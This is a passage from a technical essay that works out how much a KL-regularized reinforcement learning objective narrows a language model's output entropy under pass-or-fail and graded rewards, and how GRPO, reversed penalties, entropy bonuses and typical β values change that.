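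The formula also locates the peak in entropy that some of the earlier examples showed. Its derivative with respect to μ is log[(1 − μ)/μ] + H₁ − H₀, which is zero when

μ/(1 − μ) = exp(H₁)/exp(H₀)

Entropy is greatest when the odds of passing equal the ratio of the effective number of passing outputs to the effective number of failing ones. The total effective number is then exp(H₁) + exp(H₀). In the five-output example, the two numbers are 2.86 and 2, so entropy peaks at a pass rate of 0.589, where it is log 4.86, or 1.581 nats. If the reference policy's pass rate is already above the peak, a stronger reward can only lower entropy. If passing and failing outputs are equally varied, the peak is at a pass rate of 50%, so on a hard prompt the target gains entropy as its pass rate rises to 50% and loses it afterwards.

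### Are wrong answers more varied than right ones?

The difference H₀ − H₁ has no upper limit, and its effect is greatest on hard prompts, where most of the probability starts on wrong answers. The table gives the implied narrowing as β goes to 0 for three values of this difference. Negative entries are gains in entropy.

| Reference pass rate p | H₀ = H₁ | H₀ − H₁ = 10 nats | H₀ − H₁ = −10 nats |
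|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 9.96 | −9.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 9.33 | −8.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.69 | −4.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

Ten nats is not an extreme difference for language, because longer outputs usually have more entropy. Suppose right and wrong answers both have 0.3 nats of entropy per token, but right ones are 500 tokens long and wrong ones are 800. Then H₁ is 150 nats, H₀ is 240 nats, and with a pass rate of one half the implied narrowing is 45.7 nats. Nearly all of this narrowing would come from shorter answers. Entropy per token would stay at about 0.3 nats, so a reader comparing individual sentences might not notice any loss of variety.

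Token limits are one reason to expect wrong answers to be longer. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) sampled answers to 1,000 mathematics prompts from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the outputs, and the verifier marked those without a final answer as wrong. A limit of 32,000 tokens cut off 5.6%. The limit therefore causes some of the longest outputs to be rejected whether or not their reasoning was sound, and changing it changes p, H₀ and H₁ together.

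Many people also expect a problem to have few right solutions and countless wrong ones. An experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (2023) offers some support. It sampled five answers per problem, and the final answers varied more on difficult problems that the model got wrong. But the experiment compares different problems, while H₀ − H₁ compares right and wrong outputs for the same problem. It also looks only at final answers, and two outputs with the same final answer can have quite different reasoning.

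Conversely, a single mistake may account for most of a model's failures. Yang finds prompts on which a trained model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, often the one its base model already favored most. If the rejected outputs are nearly identical and the accepted ones are not, H₀ − H₁ is negative. This is why the target gained so much entropy in the earlier example with one dominant wrong output and 100 correct ones, where H₀ = 0 and H₁ = 4.605.

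For entropy to rise, accepted outputs must be more varied than rejected ones, by an amount that depends on the pass rate p. In the limit, entropy rises if H₁ − H₀ exceeds h(p)/(1 − p). At a pass rate of 50%, the effective number of accepted outputs must be more than four times that of rejected ones. At a pass rate of 1%, it is enough for the effective number of accepted outputs to be 6% larger.

For these reasons, H₀ and H₁ have to be measured for the model and prompts in question, which can be done with samples from the reference policy. An accepted output's probability under the filtered distribution is π_ref(y)/p, so H₁ is the mean surprisal of accepted outputs plus log p. In the five-output example, H₁ is 1.744 − 0.693 = 1.051. Likewise, H₀ is the mean surprisal of rejected outputs plus log(1 − p).

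The answer also depends on what counts as an output. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the same formulas apply to the distribution over final answers. On a problem with a single correct answer, H₁ is then 0, and as β goes to 0 the target loses all of its final-answer entropy, however varied its reasoning remains. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained with verifiable rewards have higher average entropy per token than before training but lower entropy over final answers. The drop in final-answer entropy is in the direction the target implies, and on problems the model gets right, it simply reflects that the model solves them more reliably.

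### Accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities

Since the target multiplies the reference probabilities of all accepted outputs by the same factor, the ratio between any two of them is the same as under the reference policy, at every β. In the five-output example, B is 2.2 times as likely as A under the reference policy (0.22 against 0.10), and it is still 2.2 times as likely at β = 0.5 (0.388 against 0.176). GX-Chen and colleagues stress a drawback of this result, which is that if one correct solution starts out far rarer than another, lowering β will never make it more likely relative to the other.

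The same property can be used to find where a trained policy has lost too much entropy. The pass-or-fail objective never implies any narrowing *among* the accepted outputs, so if their conditional entropy falls below H₁, the policy has departed from the target, whatever β was. When the collapsed policy passes, it chooses C with probability 0.898 and A and B with 0.051 each, so its entropy among accepted outputs is 0.400 nats, down from 1.051. Its rejected outputs are still equally likely, as under the reference policy. Applying the entropy formula with these conditional entropies shows that the policy is 0.98 × (1.051 − 0.400) = 0.638 nats below the target with the same 98% pass rate, and all of this is lost variety among correct answers.

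Dang and colleagues show that a training algorithm can, in principle, preserve the probability ratios among good actions. In their setting with several equally good actions, adding the KL penalty to REINFORCE stops the policy from drifting to a single action. If training converges to a policy that still gives every action some probability, the good actions keep their initial relative probabilities. Their conclusion that diversity never improves under the penalty is true of variety among the good actions, but total entropy can rise if the reference policy put most of its probability on one bad action.

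### The target's pass@k is never lower

Researchers often judge diversity by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent outputs to a prompt is correct. For a policy with pass rate ρ, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − ρ)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

The target's pass rate μ is never below p, because e^λ is at least 1. So for any k and β, the target's pass@k is at least as high as the reference policy's, and it is strictly higher when p is between 0 and 1. If the reference policy passes a prompt 1% of the time, its pass@100 is 63%. At β = 1, which makes the reward very weak by current standards, the target's pass rate on that prompt is 2.7% and its pass@100 is 93%. Since the inequality holds on each prompt, it also holds for the average over any set of prompts.

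Because the ratios are constant, the target multiplies the probability of every accepted output by μ/p, which is at least 1. No correct solution is therefore less likely under the target than under the reference policy, and all the probability that accepted outputs gain comes from rejected ones. The expected number of different correct solutions in k attempts cannot fall either. In the 45.7-nat example above, the target has lost a lot of entropy, but sampling from it still yields at least as many distinct correct solutions, on average, as sampling from the reference policy.

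Some trained models nevertheless have a lower pass@k than their base models when k is large, as Yang measured for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The target cannot explain this loss on the training prompts if the penalty uses the same base model as its reference policy and the evaluation uses the training verifier and samples directly from the policies' distributions.

The guarantee also depends on the exact form of the penalty. Yang considers a wider family of targets that raise the reference probabilities to a power before reweighting them by the reward. The change in the log-odds of passing then has an extra term, which depends on how concentrated the correct and wrong outputs are and can be negative. In the example with one dominant wrong output and 100 correct ones, squaring the reference probabilities and renormalizing would by itself cut the pass rate from 10% to about 0.01%.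 With the ordinary KL penalty, the power is 1, the extra term is zero, and the log-odds of passing rise by 1/β on every prompt that the reference policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

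## How much narrowing does a graded reward imply?

Under the target, a pass-or-fail reward leaves accepted outputs in their original proportions, but a graded reward changes the proportions even among high-scoring outputs. This is because a reward model gives nearly every output a different score, and the target raises each output's probability relative to those scored slightly lower. The amount of narrowing depends on the size of the reward differences compared with β and on how many outputs score near the top.

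### Small differences in reward

By the ratio formula from GX-Chen and colleagues, a reward advantage of β multiplies an output's relative probability by e, or about 2.7, and an advantage of 10β multiplies it by about 22,000. A reward difference of 0.1 therefore gives a factor of about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, but only 7.4 at β = 0.05 and 1.1 at β = 1.

These factors also apply to errors in the reward. A reward model is fitted to a limited number of human choices, so some of the difference between two scores is noise. An error of 0.005 changes relative probabilities by about 10% at β = 0.05 and by a factor of 148 at β = 0.001. If β is small enough, an error in the third decimal place can make one of two equally good answers much more likely than the other under the target.

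If two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, there may be a value of β at which the target's preference flips. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a policy with two good modes, or peaks of probability. The first has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under π_ref. The second has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95, so it starts out about 6.7 times less likely. The two are equally likely under the target when

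β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

In the simulation, the first mode was more likely under the policy at β = 0.15, and the second was more likely at β = 0.10. Both modes remained common only within a fairly narrow range of β. The first was 4 times as likely as the second at β = 0.5, but the second was 22 times as likely as the first at β = 0.05 and about 10 billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

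### Gaussian rewards

To get from pairs of outputs to entropy, we need the distribution of rewards under π_ref. Suppose that it is Gaussian (bell-shaped) across outputs to a single prompt, with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(λr) for a Gaussian is exp(λm₀ + λ²σ²/2), so

A(λ) = λm₀ + λ²σ²/2

Differentiating once gives the target's mean reward, m₀ + σ²/β, and differentiating again gives the reward's variance, which stays at σ². The reward distribution therefore moves up without changing shape. Substituting into KL = λA′ − A gives

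KL(π*‖π_ref) = σ²/(2β²)

Only the ratio σ/β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The mean reward rises by σ/β standard deviations, so a rise of k standard deviations requires k²/2 nats of divergence.

If surprisal is unrelated to reward, the mean surprisal does not change, so the implied narrowing equals the KL divergence. With σ = 1, this is 0.5 nats at β = 1, 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 50 nats at β = 0.1, which reduces the effective number of outputs by factors of 1.6, 7.4 and 5 × 10²¹ respectively.

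Now suppose that surprisal has standard deviation τ and correlation ρ with reward. Suppose also that the average surprisal of outputs with a given reward is a linear function of that reward, as it is when the two are jointly Gaussian. The slope of the line is ρτ/σ. Since the target's mean reward is higher by σ²/β, its mean surprisal is higher by ρστ/β, and the entropy identity gives

H(π_ref) − H(π*) = σ²/(2β²) − ρστ/β

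The table shows the implied narrowing in nats for σ = 1 and τ = 10. Negative entries are gains in entropy.

| β | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 50 | 20 |

The KL divergence is the same in all three columns, so someone who logged only the divergence at β = 0.5 would see 2 nats whether the target had lost 8 nats of entropy or gained 4. A moderate tendency for common outputs to score well quadruples the narrowing. The opposite tendency, which could come from a preference for longer answers, prevents a loss of entropy only while the penalty is fairly strong. With ρ = 0.3, the entropy gain peaks at 4.5 nats at β = 1/3 and becomes a loss below β = 1/6, because the divergence grows as 1/β² and the change in surprisal only as 1/β.

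The Gaussian assumption is hard to check at the high rewards that the target favors. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the target's typical output scores 10 standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. Sampling from a Gaussian gives a value that high about once in 10²³ draws. A thousand sampled rewards reach only a little beyond three standard deviations, so even if they fit a Gaussian perfectly, they would provide no evidence about the outputs that the target favors.

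### When only a few outputs are left

The Gaussian formula cannot hold at every β, since entropy cannot fall below zero. Bernard Derrida studied an equivalent problem in 1980 with the *random energy model*, a simplified model of disordered magnetic materials. The model has a huge number of states, each with an energy drawn independently from the same Gaussian. The probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. If we replace energy with minus the reward and temperature with β, this distribution is the target for a uniform reference policy.

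Let π_ref spread its probability evenly over e^S outputs, so that its entropy is S. The number of outputs with a reward near k standard deviations above the mean is then roughly exp(S − k²/2). This drops to about one at k = √(2S), so the best output scores about σ√(2S) above the mean. The target's typical outputs are at k = σ/β, and there are about exp(S − σ²/(2β²)) of them. They run out when

β = σ/√(2S)

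A 500-token answer at 0.4 nats per token has entropy S = 200 nats. With σ = 1, the threshold is then β = 0.05.

The change at the threshold is abrupt. At β = 0.1, the target has lost 50 nats, but the remaining 150 nats leave e¹⁵⁰ effective outputs, so two samples would almost never be identical. Below the threshold, a handful of top-scoring outputs have most of the probability. In the random energy model, the average probability that two samples are identical is 1 minus the ratio of β to its threshold value. For S = 200, this is 0.5 at β = 0.025 and 0.98 at β = 0.001. The threshold falls slowly as answers get longer, since halving it requires four times the entropy.

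The weak point of this model is that it assumes independent rewards, so changing one comma in an answer would give it an unrelated reward. A sensible reward model should score close paraphrases about equally. Suppose instead that the outputs fall into e⁵⁰ groups, each containing e¹⁵⁰ wordings of one idea with exactly the same reward. Only e⁵⁰ independent rewards remain, so as β falls, the target concentrates on a few groups sooner, at β = 1/√100 = 0.1, twice the previous threshold. However, the wordings within a group keep their relative probabilities, so the entropy never falls below 150 nats and the target never concentrates on a single text.

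GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that collapse is built into the objective. In the conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they write that under common settings the target's probability "concentrates on a single high-reward region". A region can contain an enormous number of texts, so the entropy over whole outputs may still be high. Someone who wants different story plots may still reasonably call that a collapse.

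Rewards can also depend on each other because they build up along the text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, study a reference policy that is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one, with a state standing for the last few tokens. The reward is a sum of contributions from neighboring states. They prove that the target is then a Markov chain too. Its probability of moving from state a to state b is the product of three factors:

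- the reference probability of that move
- the exponential of the move's own reward divided by β
- the reward-weighted total of all continuations from b, divided by the same total from a

These probabilities settle to nearly constant values far from the end of a long output. Each extra stretch of text then adds a roughly constant amount of divergence and of entropy. At a fixed β, a longer output therefore loses more entropy in total but also has more left, so the target does not shrink to a few texts.

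Suppose an output has 289 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options worth +1/17 and −1/17. The total reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the reference entropy is 200 nats, as in the independent case. At β = 0.05, the target gives the better option at each position probability 0.913, and its entropy is 85 nats. If each output's reward were instead drawn independently with the same mean and standard deviation, almost no entropy would remain. Real reward models probably mix these kinds of dependence, so σ/√(2S) is a rough guide to when to worry, not a prediction.

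### Caps, ties and heavy tails

Real rewards may not be Gaussian, and the shape of the upper tail can matter more than the standard deviation. The next two examples are not Gaussian but also have a standard deviation of 1.

In the first, the reward has a maximum, and outputs fall short of it by an exponentially distributed amount with mean s = 1. Many outputs are then close to the cap. Reweighting by exp(r/β) leaves the shortfall exponential but divides its mean by n = 1 + s/β, and the divergence is

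KL(π*‖π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This narrowing grows only logarithmically as β shrinks. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when no two outputs tie, the target exactly matches best-of-n sampling for this shape of reward distribution and no other. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. At β = 0.1, perfect training would give the same result as keeping the best of 11 samples.

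In the second alternative, the upper tail is exponential, so rewards have no cap and very high rewards are more common than under a Gaussian. The number of outputs at reward r falls like exp(−r/s), while the weight of each output rises like exp(r/β). If β is below s, the weight rises faster than the number falls, and the few highest-scoring outputs dominate regardless of how many outputs there are. In that case, with infinitely many outputs, Z would be infinite and the target distribution would not exist.

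The table gives the implied narrowing in nats for each shape, starting from e²⁰⁰ equally likely outputs with independent rewards.

| β | Exponential below a cap | Gaussian | Exponential upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 2 | nearly 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 50 | nearly 200 |
| 0.05 | 2.09 | nearly 200 | nearly 200 |

At β = 2, all three losses are small. At β = 0.1, they range from 1.5 nats to almost all of the entropy, so σ and β alone are not enough to estimate the narrowing.

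For any reward with a maximum r_max, a simple bound replaces these special cases. Let q be the probability that π_ref gives to outputs scoring within β of the maximum. These outputs contribute at least q·exp(r_max/β − 1) to Z, so log Z ≥ r_max/β − 1 + log q. The divergence is the target's mean reward divided by β, minus log Z, and the mean reward cannot exceed r_max. Therefore

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ 1 + log(1/q)

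If one in a thousand reference outputs scores within β of the maximum, the divergence is at most 7.9 nats. The bound is useful when near-maximal outputs are common enough to appear in a sample. The bound applies only to the divergence, so the entropy loss can be larger if the top-scoring outputs are much more common than average under π_ref.

When outputs tie exactly for the top score, a graded reward acts much like a pass-or-fail one. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. At β = 0.05, the target policy multiplies the odds of an output that scores 9, relative to one that scores 10, by e⁻²⁰, so it is close to the reference policy conditioned on a score of 10, unless such outputs are extremely rare. The pass-or-fail formulas then apply, with p as the probability of a top score under the reference policy.

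A developer can deliberately create ties by clipping the reward, so that every score above some level is treated as equal to that level. If rewards are Gaussian and the developer clips them at two standard deviations above the mean, 2.3% of reference outputs tie for the top. The divergence then never exceeds −log 0.023, or about 3.8 nats, however small β is. However, training no longer favors an excellent answer over one that just reaches the clipping level.

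### Rewards that favor likely text

A reward can also include a preference for text that the reference policy already finds likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preference data contain such a *typicality bias*. They cite findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. To model the bias, they split the reward into a part r₀ for true quality and a part for likelihood:

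r = r₀ + α·log π_ref

(They also include a term that is the same for all outputs to a prompt, which cancels.) Substituting this into the formula for the target gives

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β)·exp(r₀/β)

If α is positive, the exponent on π_ref is greater than 1, so the target sharpens the reference policy as well as reweighting it by quality. With an exponent of 2, an answer twice as likely as another of equal quality becomes four times as likely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias acts as a tiebreaker when many answers are equally good, as in creative writing, and that even a perfect reward model and optimizer would not prevent this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as preference datasets grow, so more data would not help either.

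To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a logistic model that uses the difference in log-likelihood between the two responses to predict which one people rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness lowered the estimates to between 0.46 and 0.49.

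They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the comparison does not hold quality fixed, and better responses may be more likely anyway. One of the four datasets also uses GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

It would be a mistake to put α = 0.57 straight into the exponent. At β = 0.05 this would give 1 + 0.57/0.05 = 12.4, and an answer twice as likely as another would become about 5,400 times as likely. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the *average* log-likelihood per token, while log π_ref in the formula is the total over the whole output. For answers that are all T tokens long, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent is

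1 + α/(βT)

With T = 200, the exponent is 1.057, and an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2.08 times as likely. For a 20-token joke, the exponent is 1.57, and the same twofold difference becomes threefold. The estimated bias therefore affects the relative probabilities of short outputs much more. These figures also assume that training uses the reward on the fitted model's scale, where a one-point difference multiplies the odds of being preferred by e. If a developer rescales the reward, α changes by the same factor.

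A small exponent can still have a large effect on entropy if the reference policy's outputs vary widely in surprisal. Suppose that r₀ is constant and surprisal is Gaussian with standard deviation τ. The reward is then a linear function of surprisal, so ρ = −1 and σ = ατ/T. Writing γ for the exponent, the Gaussian formula becomes

H(π_ref) − H(π*) = τ²(γ² − 1)/2

For γ = 1.057, this is 5.9 nats if τ = 10 and 53 nats if τ = 30. The HelpSteer fit suggests that τ can be even larger. A one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood difference multiplied the odds of being preferred by 1.42, so the standard deviation was log(1.42)/0.57, or about 0.62 nats per token. Over 200 tokens that would be more than 120 nats. However, pairs in a preference dataset need not vary in the same way as samples from a single model, so τ has to be measured on samples from the reference policy.

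### β values in practice

In their early work on RLHF, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and used a controller to reach it, rather than fixing β, according to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models. The controller raised β when the divergence was too high and lowered it when the divergence was too low, by at most 2% per update. Choosing the divergence makes the result independent of the reward's scale. If rewards are Gaussian, a target of 10 nats corresponds to β = 1/√20, or about 0.22, when σ = 1, and to about 1.12 when σ = 5. In both cases, the implied narrowing is 10 nats if surprisal is unrelated to reward.

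Lambert describes a later shift to small fixed values or no penalty, citing open-instruct, a public training codebase that uses β = 0.05. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which trained policies on groups of reward models, reports results for coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3. GX-Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 on a simple verifiable task. The table shows the narrowing, in nats, that each β would imply for a Gaussian reward unrelated to surprisal.

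| β | Example of use | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | *Helping or Herding?*, highest | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | GX-Chen and colleagues, highest | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.05 | open-instruct | 2 | 200 |
| 0.01 | *Helping or Herding?*, lowest | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | GX-Chen and colleagues, lowest | 5,000 | 500,000 |

The loss can't exceed the reference policy's entropy, so an entry above that amount means the target would have concentrated on a few top-scoring outputs. The two right-hand columns differ by a factor of 100, so a published β is of little use for estimating the loss without the standard deviation of the reward. The relevant standard deviation is the one among outputs to the same prompt. The standard deviation over a whole dataset also includes differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't affect the target.

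If β is unknown, the rise in reward gives a lower bound on the divergence, because no policy with the same mean reward is closer to the reference than the target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on creative questions with a learned reward. The average score rose from 10.94 to 14.80 with GRPO and to 15.56 with RLOO, another policy-gradient algorithm. If the reward were Gaussian with σ = 1, the divergence would be at least 7.4 nats for GRPO and 10.7 for RLOO. With σ = 2, it would be at least 1.9 and 2.7 nats.

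The scores in *Helping or Herding?* allow a rough test of the Gaussian assumption. For policies trained on the average of several of its largest reward models, the mean score on a helpfulness task rose as the penalty weakened:

| β | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 2.48 | 2.56 |

With a Gaussian reward, the target's mean reward rises linearly with 1/β. Between β = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the score rose by 0.315 while 1/β rose by 1.67, which implies a reward variance of 0.19. At that rate, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.01 would have added 18 points to the score. It added 1.5, as one would expect if good outputs were already scoring close to a maximum.

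The same scores give an estimate of the divergence. As β falls, each small gain in mean reward raises the divergence by that gain divided by β, in nats. Summing these increases between successive values of β gives an extra divergence of 19 to 38 nats from β = 0.3 to β = 0.01. A Gaussian reward distribution with a variance of 0.19 would give about 940 nats.

This calculation assumes that each policy reached its target and that the reported scores track the reward used in training. But for policies trained on the smallest reward models, the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 when the coefficient went from 0.05 to 0.025. A target's mean reward cannot fall as β decreases, so either training missed the target or the score measured something different from the training reward. The estimate of 19 to 38 nats is therefore tentative, but the scores don't support extrapolating the Gaussian formula to small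 β.

Several recent recipes for training models to use tools have no KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. He and his colleagues on TMax found that a small penalty made collapses during training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. When β is 0 and a graded reward has one best output, the optimal policy always produces that output and has no entropy.

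## How do other objectives change the expected narrowing, and is the target itself at fault?

The formula π_ref·exp(r/β) gives the best policy for only one objective, and many training runs use a variant. A different penalty, reward scaling or entropy term changes how much narrowing perfect training would produce. The table shows the best policies for the five-output example at β = 0.5. The reference policy passes half the time and has an entropy of 1.565 nats.

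| Objective | Pass rate | Entropy (nats) | Implied narrowing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.881 | 1.374 | 0.192 |
| The same, plus an entropy bonus of weight 0.5 | 0.767 | 1.537 | 0.028 |
| Reward minus β·KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.809 | 1.470 | 0.095 |
| GRPO with large groups and β·KL(π‖π_ref) | 1.000 | 1.051 | 0.514 |
| GRPO with large groups and β·KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.947 | 1.239 | 0.327 |
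| Reward alone | 1.000 | 0 to 1.099 | 0.467 to 1.565 |

Among the objectives with a penalty, the implied narrowing varies by a factor of 18 at the same β.

### Adding an entropy bonus

Suppose a developer adds η·H(π) to the usual objective. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then proportional to

π_ref^(β/(β+η))·exp(r/(β+η))

The proof is the same as before, except that the terms in log π now have a total weight of β + η. Collecting them turns the objective into a constant minus (β + η) times the KL divergence from this policy.

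The bonus flattens the reference policy, because the exponent on π_ref is below 1. It also weakens the reward, because β + η replaces β. In the example, the weaker reward accounts for the drop in pass rate from 0.881 to 0.767. The ordinary target at β = 1 weakens the reward by the same amount without flattening π_ref. It has the same entropy as the target with the bonus, 1.537 nats, but a lower pass rate, 0.731. Flattening raises the pass rate here because the accepted outputs are on average rarer than the rejected ones.

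The new target is also the ordinary target π* raised to the power β/(β+η) and renormalized, which is equivalent to sampling whole outputs from π* at a temperature of 1 + η/β. At a fixed β, the bonus therefore never lowers the target's entropy. A small bonus can have a large effect if β is even smaller. With β = 0.001 and η = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an output's relative probability by about 9,000 with the bonus and about 10⁴³ without it.

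### Reversing the penalty

The reversed penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's outputs instead of the trained policy's. To find its best policy, differentiate the objective with respect to π(y), with a multiplier Λ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, so π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. In general it has no closed form, but for a pass-or-fail reward it is the larger root of a quadratic:

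Λ = [1 + β + √((1 + β)² − 4β(1 − p))] / 2

The target's pass rate is βp/(Λ − 1). The target again multiplies the probability of every accepted output by one factor and that of every rejected output by another, so the earlier entropy formula still holds with this pass rate. If the two penalties give the same pass rate, they have the same target, so reversing the penalty changes only the pass rate that each β gives. As β shrinks, the probability of failing falls in proportion to β instead of exponentially. For p = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the target fails 2.4% of the time, compared with 2 times in a billion under the usual penalty.

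For graded rewards, the two penalties give targets with different shapes. If only two outputs are possible, and they are equally likely under π_ref but differ in reward by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), makes the better one 200 times as likely as the other. The usual penalty makes it 10⁴³ times as likely. This fits the common description of the reversed penalty as "mass covering".

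GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition is unreliable in reinforcement learning, and a larger example supports them. In the earlier case of e²⁰⁰ equally likely outputs with independent Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1, the best output scores about 20 above the mean. Λ must therefore be at least 20, and an ordinary output keeps at most about β/20 of its reference probability. At β = 1, ordinary outputs together have 5% of the probability, and the other 95% must go to the best output. The entropy falls from 200 nats to about 10, whereas under the usual penalty at β = 1 it falls by only 0.5 nats. The reversed penalty permits this collapse because reducing every ordinary output to 5% of its former probability adds only log 20, or 3 nats, to the penalty, while the expected reward rises by 19 points.

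### GRPO standardizes the reward

For each group of G outputs, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the result for pass-or-fail rewards, large groups and the usual penalty. At a pass rate μ, the reward's standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), so standardizing widens the gap between passing and failing from 1 to 1/√(μ(1 − μ)). If training settles at a pass rate μ, it satisfies

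log[μ/(1 − μ)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + 1/(β√(μ(1 − μ)))

apart from a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Mroueh treats training as a series of rounds, each using the previous round's pass rate on the right-hand side, and proves that the limiting pass rate is higher than p.

The standard deviation is at most one half, so with large groups the reward has at least twice the weight it has in the plain objective. That weight also grows as the policy improves. In the five-output example at β = 0.5, the pass rate reaches 0.982 after one round, and after two rounds the policy fails 3 times in 10 million. Without the small constant, the equation for p = 0.5 has no solution below β ≈ 1.51. At β = 2, the pass rate settles at 0.765, compared with 0.622 for the plain objective. The accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities, so even when the pass rate approaches 1, the policy approaches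 the filtered distribution rather than a single answer.

Smaller groups limit the effect. The standardized gap is at most √(G − 1), which it reaches when all but one of the G outputs in a group get the same reward. With 16 samples and β = 0.5, the log-odds of passing can rise by at most 7.7, enough to take the pass rate from 50% to 99.96%. With groups of two, the average gap is 1 and the log-odds rise by 1/β, as in the plain objective. These results follow from formulas in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025). The group size is therefore part of the objective, although developers usually choose it for computational reasons.

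Standardization also removes the dependence on the reward's scale, which made published values of β hard to interpret. If a graded reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the target's rewards have the same standard deviation, so GRPO with large groups settles at λ = 1/(βσ). The KL divergence is then 1/(2β²) for every σ. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in TRL, a widely used training library, this is 312 nats. As before, a Gaussian is a poor approximation at such extreme rewards.

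### The penalty in the code

The last two GRPO rows of the table differ in the direction of the penalty, and the difference comes from how GRPO estimates it. For each sampled output, GRPO computes

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

If the outputs come from π, the average of this expression is KL(π‖π_ref). But training differentiates the expression with the samples held fixed, which ignores the effect of changing π on which outputs appear. Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting gradient matches that of the reversed penalty when the sampling policy and the trained policy are the same. For large groups, training can stop only at a policy that satisfies

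π(y) = π_ref(y) / [1 − (r(y) − m)/(βs)]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π. This is the target for the reversed penalty with βs in place of β. Summing over accepted outputs gives the pass rate:

μ = [1 + 2β²p + √(1 + 4β²p(1 − p))] / (2(1 + β²))

which is never below 1/(1 + β²) if p is above zero. At β = 0.04 that minimum is 99.8%, however hard the prompt. Vojnovic and Yun recover the ordinary target by making two changes to GRPO. They multiply each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the sampling policy's, and they stop dividing by the standard deviation. One difference remains, because an output's own reward is part of the mean that GRPO subtracts. This shrinks the reward term by a factor of 1 − 1/G, so with groups of four the effective β is a third higher than the nominal one.

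This analysis treats each output as a single choice, but language models choose token by token, and implementations usually add up a penalty for each token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four such implementations in training on samples from the current policy. Only one of them, which subtracts the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) from the reward, gives the correct gradient for KL(π‖π_ref) over whole outputs. If a developer puts the same log-ratio directly into the loss instead, its average gradient is zero, so the run has no penalty on average, whatever the value of β. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems this way and found that training became unstable at several values of β.

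Two runs that report the same β can therefore have different targets, and one of them may have no unique target at all.

### No penalty, and best-of-n sampling

Without a penalty, every policy that always passes scores the same, so the objective has no unique target. In the five-output example, the implied narrowing can be anything from 0.467 to 1.565 nats. The filtered distribution is a natural baseline for such a run, but choosing it is a convention, because a policy that always answers A scores equally well.

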